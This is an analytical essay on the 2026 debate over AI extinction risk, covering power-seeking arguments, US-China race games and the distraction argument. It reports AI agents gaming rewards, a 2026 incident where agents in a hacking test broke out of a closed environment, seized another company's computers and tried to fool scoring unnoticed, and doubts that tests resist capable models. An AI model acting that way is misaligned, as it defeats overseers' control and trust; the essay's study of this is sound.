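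Many researchers share part of this view. The news site Cybernews polled 103 of them in October 2026, and 52.4 per cent said that human-level AI would require a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Only 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough. But 66 per cent said that human-level AI already existed or would arrive within five years, so some of those who think a breakthrough is needed must expect it soon. The sample is small, but it shows why needing a breakthrough doesn't tell us how far off human-level AI is.

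Recent results also make it harder to say that current methods have stalled. In October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematical work by one of its models. Mathematics is a favourable subject for AI because a computer can often check the answers, so success there does little to resolve LeCun's doubts about AI in the physical world. But a system that could hack and persuade might be dangerous even if it could not do simple physical tasks.

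### Would AI systems seek power?

An AI could be very capable and still do no harm if it didn't seek control. Many advocates think it would seek control, because power helps with almost any goal. An AI whose goal is to cure diseases or win at chess will do better with more money and computers, and it can't achieve that goal if someone switches it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

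Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reasoning conflates claims of very different strength. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. And an agent that seeks some power may not seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument that AI could cause human extinction needs the strongest claim, that agents will seek that much power, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

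One argument that the danger is real starts from mistakes in training. Developers reward an AI for something they can measure, which may not be what they want. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue, but says that no known example comes close to the degree of error needed for catastrophe, and that many involve very simple systems. Language models understand a good deal about morality and what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

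Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on an influential 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define an agent's power in a situation *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in situation *s* now, and V\* is the total reward from the best course of action starting there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards, and E is an average over the goals it might have. Power in this sense is the agent's ability to do well in future whatever its goal turns out to be. Turner and colleagues prove that situations with more options tend to give the agent more power.

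A simplified example shows how the theorem applies to shutdown. Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. If its goal is equally likely to favour each state, being switched off is the best outcome under only a third of possible goals. Under the other two thirds, the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad replies by replacing the example's single "off" state with a closed region of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. If four of the six possible outcomes are such states, two thirds of goals favour entering the region and staying there. If this works, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. It might fail because an intelligent agent would see that counting sheep is much like being off, but in that case counting possible goals was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

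He also objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on a random rearrangement of them. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but the number of harmful options doesn't make him more likely to choose one. The theorem doesn't describe how training shapes an AI's goals, which is what matters.

Advocates have two good replies. First, Thorstad's strong claim is about a wide range of intelligent agents, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad begins with, claims only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power on a large scale. One sufficiently capable system might be enough. Second, a model's answer to a moral question in conversation is poor evidence of what it will do during a long task with access to tools. Neither reply proves that AI is dangerous, however, and Thorstad claims only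 that the leading arguments fail to prove this, not that AI will be safe.

### Human failings and chances to intervene

Other sceptics grant that AI could be dangerous but think people can prevent the worst by ordinary means. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two popular arguments of this kind. They also examine the distraction argument, which is more about priorities than whether the danger is real. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check each step of the reasoning.

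They call the first the Argument from Human Frailty.

1. AI threatens humanity's existence only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, ignorance or malice.
2. If that is so, reducing the relevant failings reduces the threat.
3. The threat can therefore be reduced in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce these failings anyway.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

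The conclusion is that there is little need to do so. Swoboda and colleagues think step 5 is weak, because a government can do both, and may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter. Step 1 is also doubtful, because careful researchers working separately might produce results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too, but by that standard every accident with any technology comes from human failings, and the argument is no longer specific to AI.

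The second is the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument.

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, the surrender of the resources it needs, the full automation of the economy, the granting of access to weapons of mass destruction, and the failure to switch it off.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

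Some commentators argue that people can prevent the catastrophe if they choose well. The psychologist Steven Pinker said that anyone worried about a doomsday computer should not build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, but by 2023 he was warning of existential risk from the misuse of AI.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists. They argue that it could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, and copy itself to many places. But these abilities follow largely from defining a superintelligence as something that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The power switch and the need for human-made chips would still do much to limit an AI that was dangerous but less capable.

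Deciding not to build such a system is more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build it and then agree not to. New abilities sometimes appear in models without warning, and no leading laboratory paused as requested in the 2023 letter. Pinker's advice is close to what advocates such as Soares want, but they disagree with him about whether companies will follow it without a law.

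### What the 2026 incidents show

The break-in at Hugging Face tests several of these arguments. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, though nobody had told them to attack another company. They took control of somebody else's computers to get a high score, a modest case of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts.

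The incident also counts against the idea that an AI will have only the powers people choose to give it. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek, the agents found their own way out of a closed environment, and OpenAI's researchers didn't know about it while the test was running. In at least this case, the answer to Schmidt's question about whether people would notice was no. Thorstad's point about simple systems is weaker too, since these were among the most capable models in existence and they still pursued the score instead of what their developers wanted.

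The agents in the incident were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what they had been asked to do. The incident therefore doesn't show that they wanted power for its own sake or meant to harm anyone. It also doesn't show that they could have kept running without OpenAI's hardware, let alone killed people on a large scale. The 44 cases in METR's May report prove that agents sometimes act against their users' intentions, but calculating how often would also require knowing how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

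The argument from these events to extinction also relies on a forecast that agents will become much more capable and that control over them won't improve as fast. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, stresses a different change, which is that people are handing more of the economy, and even decisions about whom to kill in war, to AI, so the same misbehaviour could do more damage later. A sceptic can answer that companies will learn from a public embarrassment and build better barriers. The break-in is evidence that control can fail, but it doesn't show which of these forecasts is right.

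### Where the two sides part

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast to find where such disagreements begin. The podcast is a long-running interview series whose guests include many prominent AI researchers.

Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and a third combined their work, filling in premises the speaker had left unstated. The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each matching an optimistic argument with a pessimistic one by a different speaker, and classified the conclusions as contradictory in 82 per cent of the pairs.

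For each contradictory pair, the models looked for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers. The table compares the kinds of premise in root disagreements with the kinds speakers used in general. Definitions make up the rest.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
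| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The speakers talked about facts more than anything else but disagreed about them much less than one would expect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. They differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with defensive systems that work like spam filters, and thinks new discoveries will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares controlling AI permanently to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years, with no second chance after a mistake.

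Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the results depend on the models' judgement of which claims conflict. Two human reviewers checked how well the models had extracted the arguments in 200 of the reasoning chains and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover how the models classified the disagreements. The general finding is still plausible, and it would explain why two people can accept the same account of the Hugging Face break-in and disagree as much as before. Koçak and colleagues are fairly hopeful, because research and time can settle disputes about causes and forecasts more easily than disputes about values. An advocate would answer that some of these forecasts can't be tested safely.

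### How much evidence is enough?

Governments have to decide before these disputes are settled. Thorstad thinks that officials' unusual level of concern about extinction calls for an equally strong argument, and that nobody has yet supplied one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue on grounds of legitimacy that when a democratic government restricts what people may do, it should give reasons they can be expected to accept, and that a contested guess about the end of the world is not such a reason.

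Advocates reply that the possible loss is so large that even a sceptic should accept some costly precautions. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, a law that reduces it by a tenth removes one percentage point, saving an expected 80 million lives in a world of 8 billion people. If the risk is only 0.01 per cent, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate, the same law still saves an expected 80,000 lives.

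Critics see the same calculation as a reason to distrust the method. When the stakes are this large, almost any estimate of the risk above zero will justify almost any law, and nobody can check the estimate. The assumption that the law would cut the risk by a tenth is just as uncertain, and a bad law might increase the risk.

Commentators also disagree about who should have to produce the evidence. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof can lead governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. Much of the relevant evidence is inside the companies, which have little reason to look for bad news and can limit what outsiders see, as OpenAI did when it restricted the inquiry into the break-in to one week. The three researchers therefore want early laws that make companies collect and share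 information. Narayanan and Kapoor, though sceptical about extinction, also support more transparency.

The harder question for governments is when to act. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). If he is right, a government that waits for experts to agree may act too late, but acting now could burden a useful technology for decades because of a danger that never arrives, if LeCun is right.

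The amount of evidence a government needs also depends on what it proposes to do. A duty to report serious incidents imposes little burden, and legislators can repeal it, so a plausible risk is enough to justify it. A worldwide halt would need a much stronger case. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a middle option, in which developers would stop only when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Both sides would then have to say in advance what result would change their minds. But the method depends on tests that a capable model can't fool, and the agents at OpenAI were trying to fool the scoring.

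## Would slowing down cost more than it saves?

A government can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still reject advocates' calls to slow down, because slowing down has its own risks and costs. JD Vance, the US vice-president, took this position at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He did not dismiss every safety concern, but he thought opportunity should come first.

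His speech touched on three arguments that opponents of a slowdown still use. They say that slowing down would give China the lead, that regulation holds back growth, medicine and jobs, and that strict rules hurt small firms and open models, which anyone can download and run.

### Handing the lead to China

The argument about China has four premises.

1. If the United States slows down, China won't.
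2. China is close enough to take the lead during an American slowdown.
3. The country that leads in AI will gain a large and lasting advantage.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger that a slowdown would avert.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, argued on 13 September 2026 that the United States shouldn't slow down, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times. He accepted that models had to be safe and wanted to pursue safety while staying ahead of China. According to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), he added two days later that AI companies could regulate themselves.

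President Trump went further in his posts of 14 September, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and saying that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Trump denies the danger outright, but Johnson's argument doesn't depend on that denial.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. Trump put the American lead at about a year, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. If he is right, a three-month slowdown would shrink the lead but not eliminate it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But a lead in chips isn't the same as a lead in models. A temporary slowdown may also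 be hard to end once officials have imposed it. Bessent also argues that the lead protects Americans now, because hackers already use "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

People disagree about the third premise for reasons mostly unrelated to extinction. LeCun, for instance, doubts that anyone could keep a decisive lead. If he is right, slowing down is less risky and racing brings less benefit.

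### The race as a game

The fourth premise compares two dangers, and a simple game shows how the comparison works. Suppose two equally matched countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or proceed slowly and carefully. A careful country may still get there first. The numbers are illustrative.

- Being first with a safe system is worth 10 points to a country, and being second is worth nothing.
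- If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one races, its chance is 80 per cent.
- If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its system. Nobody then gets the prize, and both countries lose *L* points. If the winner was careful, there is no such risk.

If both countries are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 10, or 5 points. If both race, each can expect 0.5 × 0.85 × 10 − 0.15*L*, or 4.25 − 0.15*L*. If only one races, it can expect 0.8 × (8.5 − 0.15*L*), or 6.8 − 0.12*L*, and its careful rival can expect 2 − 0.12*L*. The table gives one country's expected points for three values of *L*.

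| Loss if control fails (*L*) | Both careful | It races, rival careful | It is careful, rival races | Both race | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 2.75 | Race whatever the rival does |
| 40 | 5 | 2 | −2.8 | −1.75 | Do what the rival does |
| 100 | 5 | −5.2 | −10 | −10.75 | Be careful whatever the rival does |

When *L* is 10, Johnson's conclusion follows. Racing scores higher than being careful whether the rival is careful (5.6 points to 5) or racing (2.75 to 0.8). So both countries race and get 2.75 points each instead of the 5 they would get if both were careful, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When *L* is 40, each country does best by doing what the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to be careful.

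A country's best choice depends on how much it would lose in a catastrophe. If the loss is above 15 points, it should be careful if its rival is. The loss must be above 75 points before it should be careful even if its rival races. The second threshold is so high because being careful alone only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 12 per cent. At that threshold, the expected loss if both countries race is 15 per cent of 75 points, or 11.25, which is more than the whole prize.

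These thresholds depend heavily on the estimated risk. If the chance of losing control were 1 per cent instead of 15, they would rise to 365 and 1,475. Someone who thinks that losing control would mean extinction might put *L* even that high, but a politician who doubts the danger has little reason to stop racing. Both governments also have to be worried. If Washington put *L* at 40 and Beijing put it at 10, China would race whatever the United States did, and the best American response would be to race too.

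### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern with a more detailed model. It is partly a response to critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which had said that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for the ban it discusses.

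They set the value of a safe win at 1 and call the cost of losing control *C*. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, when the winner takes everything. A country should pause if its rival also pauses when

*C* ≥ (*W* / (1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1

and should pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ (*sW* / (1 − *s*)) × (e^*B* − 1) × *P* − 1

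Here *s* is the chance that a country keeps control if it wins by racing, which they set at 0.85, and *P* is the rival's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. *B* is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − *s*) / σ, where σ is uncertainty about the technology.

For two equal countries with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9 times the prize, close to the 1.5 and 7.5 in the simple game. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9. An agreement to share the benefits of AI would therefore make a pause easier to accept, while a leader who believes the winner takes everything has the strongest reason to race. With *W* at 1, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less likely to decide who wins.

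The model also covers unequal rivals. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both countries made the same choice. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race. The leader can pause because it would still win about 62 per cent of the time. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. Both sides of the American debate could then be partly right, since the United States might be right to slow down first and Johnson might be right that China wouldn't follow.

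Roussel and colleagues make several assumptions that favour a moratorium. They assume that a pause removes all the risk, although nobody knows whether extra time would make superintelligence safe. They treat each country as a single rational player that knows how harmful losing control would be, although real governments face elections and disagree about the danger. They include only two players, and expect that adding more would make a pause harder to sustain. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys of researchers and shares the weaknesses of those surveys.

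Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, which would bring a pause closer. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and President Biden's executive order on AI from the same year. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so American policy has not moved steadily in one direction.

### What China has said and done

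Much of the public evidence supports the first premise, that China won't slow down. According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, responded to the American calls for a slowdown by saying "Development is paramount" at a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

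Both men accepted some limits. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design or rewrite their own goals, which overlaps with Amodei's concern about self-improving AI. Gong wanted to require companies to report incidents, and pointed out that civil aviation has kept innovating under strict safety rules.

Beijing rejected Amodei's September essay, but it is hard to tell whether it objected to slowing down, because the essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the Chinese commerce ministry's attack on the essay. Experts quoted in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. Beijing might have responded differently to a proposal without the chip controls.

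The Chinese leadership has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. On the day of Trump's posts, China's spy chief warned that AI development could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. At their November summit in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

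The official talks are the best test of whether such concerns lead to cooperation. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to resume talks on AI safety. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first session took place during trade negotiations in September. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both sides announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The two announcements, compared in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

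Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

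The dialogue then seemed to lose momentum. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said the two sides had confirmed another session for 27 November. But in early December, Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear, and said Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

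These talks show that China will discuss accidents, testing and military control, but neither side has offered to slow down. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation". A Chinese critic of a slowdown could cite him just as Johnson cites China. The two governments might be in the prisoner's dilemma, or each might be waiting for the other, as in the version of the game where *L* is 40. Public statements aren't enough to tell which, because nobody has offered Beijing a mutual slowdown that both sides could verify.

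### Slowing down without relying on trust

Advocates reply that an agreement with China could rely on verification. In the version of the game where *L* is 10, a country that secretly breaks an agreement raises its expected score from 5 to 5.6. If its rival discovers the cheating early enough to catch up, both race and the cheater gets only 2.75. Cheating therefore lowers a country's expected score once the chance of early discovery exceeds about 21 per cent.

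The inspectors would therefore have to be quick, though not perfect. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and specialised chips, which makes them fairly easy to find. A better training method is much easier to hide, and a rival that discovered it late might never catch up. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a violation. Gong has raised a smaller version of this problem, saying the two countries must agree on what an AI accident is before their incident channel can work.

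Some former American officials think safety talks with China would be useful even without an agreement, because they would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

Other measures need neither a treaty nor a halt to development. A country can require developers to test their models, report incidents and protect their systems from theft. Protection from theft would also help the country keep any lead it has. One bill in Congress, by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would place independent government auditors inside AI companies and create a federal "kill switch" for AI agents, for use in an emergency.

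The simple game can include such rules. Suppose they reduce a country's own risk of losing control from 15 to 10 per cent but also reduce its chance of beating a racing rival from 50 to 45 per cent. If *L* is 10, its expected score rises slightly, from 2.75 to 2.78. If *L* is 40, it rises from −1.75 to −1.05. Rules that slowed the country more or prevented less danger could make it worse off. The China argument therefore counts much more against rules that slow a country a lot and prevent little danger than against rules in general. Roussel and colleagues leave out this middle option but suggest adding it in later work.

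Many advocates also argue that no country would win a race to superintelligence, because if nobody can control it, building it first gains a country nothing. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they were. A supporter of racing can answer that the first useful systems will be far less powerful than that but could still decide a war. Both sides could be right about different stages of the technology, in which case the difficulty is knowing when to stop racing.

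### Growth, medicine and jobs

The second argument, which doesn't depend on competition with China, is that AI will produce large gains in output, medicine and employment, and that delaying them would do more harm than a slowdown would prevent. In Paris, Vance said that excessive regulation could kill an industry just as it was taking off, and promised that AI would make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

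Slowing AI progress could cause many deaths by delaying medical treatments. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year pause delayed by a year treatments that would prevent a tenth of those deaths, 6 million more people would die. In a world of 8 billion people, the pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.075 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. That is less than a hundredth of the risk for someone who puts it at 10 per cent, but someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent should reject the pause even if it would remove the risk entirely.

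The calculation gives a death postponed by a few years the same weight as the death of a child, and it ignores future generations. It also assumes that a pause would delay medicine as much as it delayed the most capable models. Hospitals and drug companies could keep using existing systems, and a law could exempt specialised medical systems. But if the treatments depended on much more capable general models, the exemption would save fewer lives.

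The effect on growth depends mostly on the length of the delay. If AI would raise a country's annual growth from 2 to 3 per cent, starting a year late would leave the economy about 1 per cent smaller from then on. Losing the extra growth for 20 years would leave it about 18 per cent smaller. Critics who warn of stagnation usually describe something closer to a permanent ban, while Amodei talks of gaining a year or two. The critics can reply that temporary restrictions often stay in place longer than intended.

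The effect on jobs is less clear. A slowdown would delay new kinds of work, but it would also give people more time to find other jobs if AI can do theirs.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, argued that AI companies don't need new regulation to slow down. He told executives who were frightened by their own unreleased models that he would support them if they chose to be responsible, but that they should stop "pretending" they needed anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting a cartel, and said the threat of lawsuits over damaging products already gave them a reason to be cautious.

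Companies can slow down on their own, and both Altman and Amodei say theirs have done so. Altman said this put his company at a real disadvantage against competitors, which is why advocates want rules that bind rivals too. The threat of lawsuits deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from causing $10 trillion of damage than from causing $1 trillion, and after the worst disasters there might be nobody left to file a lawsuit.

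### Open models and small firms

The third argument is about who would bear the cost of strict rules. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so users can modify the model as well as use it.

1. Strict rules impose fixed costs, or make developers responsible for what other people do with their models.
2. Small firms can't easily pay the costs, and open developers can't control what users do.
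3. Such rules would therefore leave AI in the hands of a few large companies with closed models.
4. That concentration would do more harm than the rules prevented.

The first two premises are often true. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with a $10 billion budget spends 0.05 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with a $10 million budget spends half. Vance complained in Paris that European privacy law already burdened small firms in this way. Opponents of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, made a similar argument on behalf of open developers.

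Legislators could apply the strictest duties only above a certain level of spending or computing power. This would exempt most small firms from those duties, because few of them train models near the frontier. But as training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold on computing power would miss dangerous models that needed less of it.

Open models let independent researchers study systems they could otherwise access only through a company's website, and they let businesses avoid depending on a single supplier. But a developer can't recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. A "kill switch" that works in a company's data centre can't shut down a copy on someone else's computer, so a law requiring one for every powerful model would in effect ban powerful open models.

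Such a ban might also push users towards Chinese alternatives. In July, Xi urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI, and he later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). American rules couldn't stop people elsewhere from using those models. This is a good reason not to restrict open models of ordinary ability, but a weaker reason to publish one that could help somebody make a biological weapon, unless an equally dangerous model is already available.

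A narrower rule would make developers test their most capable models before publishing the weights, and hold back any that failed. Small firms that adapt existing models would be largely unaffected. Developers would still have to show that a model's safeguards survive changes by users, which they can't do by testing only the original version.

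## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

Some people who reject the advocates' warnings still want more regulation of AI. In November 2022 police in Georgia arrested a young Black man, Randal Quran Reid, for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. He spent six days in jail. Malik (2023), in *moral outsourcing from humans to machines*, reports that the warrants cited "a credible source" but rested solely on a facial recognition match. His essay first ran as a newspaper column, headlined with the claim that "fantasy fears about AI" were obscuring abuses of this kind.

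The distraction argument, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, is older than the open letters of 2023. In 2022, *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, reported a worry among experts that stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing issues. The letters turned that worry into a public quarrel between people in AI ethics and people in AI safety.

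### The steps of the argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects.
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - It lets technology executives dominate discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
   - It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
   - It leads politicians to aim their bills at AI that doesn't exist yet.
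2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it detracts from work on present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of existential risk. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but so were tobacco and energy executives in policy on their own industries, even though they usually played risks down. As for framing, companies still respond to present harms that embarrass them. When Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, the chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline.

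The second premise assumes that attention and resources are fixed, so that one cause can gain only if another loses. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, because a legislator who becomes interested in one danger from AI may go on to read about others. They accept that some trade-offs exist. Someone worried about discrimination might want developers to clean bias out of their training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless.

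Critics also make several different claims under the same name, and each needs its own evidence.

- People can follow only so many issues, so hearing about extinction might make them worry less about discrimination or fraud.
- Legislators have limited time for hearings and votes, so a bill on superintelligence might take the place of one on facial recognition.
- Funders have limited money for research, so grants for controlling future systems might come at the expense of work on existing ones.
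- Companies might get to define the problem. If the danger is a future machine that nobody controls, people may stop asking who is liable for the machines already in use.

The claims about attention, time and money hold only if these are scarce, but the claim about companies could be true even if every AI issue received more attention than before.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It argues that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything to governments. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because Christiano and others have said they see danger in the very near term, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic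 say their companies have slowed down, though neither company has shut its data centres.

### The case from AI ethics

The 2023 pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, to support its warnings. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, rejected the letter. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

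Their joint reply, published by Gebru's research institute (DAIR 2023), lists three harms that they say the letter ignored: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The charge is slightly too strong, because the letter asked for watermarks on synthetic media and mentioned disruption to the economy and democracy. Their main complaint is that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people hold a machine responsible for what its builders have done. They want companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products produce. They also want a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and migrants at automated borders.

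A *Nature* editorial in June 2023, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms. It said that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop AI and helps technology firms attract investment and resist regulation. It also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion.

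In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replies that the editors neglected a basic safety rule, that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He uses commercial aviation as a rough standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in 10 million per flight, and he thinks society should accept no more than that from a technology that might end the species. He also sees no reason to choose between addressing present harms and catastrophic risks, because regulators will have to deal with both and early decisions may limit later ones.

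Price's rule is a good answer to anyone who says that extinction deserves no attention, but it is much less useful for deciding how much attention extinction deserves. For example, a legislator could accept the rule, hold one hearing on extinction and spend the rest of the year on facial recognition.

AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of automated systems, goes further. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say that work on present risks and work on future risks could in theory support each other, but that longtermism gives such overwhelming weight to future generations that "one framework is designed to override the other."

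Suppose a policy reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million. If a trillion people might live in the future, the policy saves a million lives in expectation, more than almost any law about hiring software or policing could. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, it saves 8,000, which a legislator could reasonably weigh against other uses of her time. So the objection that talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms is strong against longtermists who calculate this way, but much weaker against advocates who don't rely on future generations. But those advocates can also reach enormous numbers if they think the risk is as high as 10 per cent and a law would cut it substantially.

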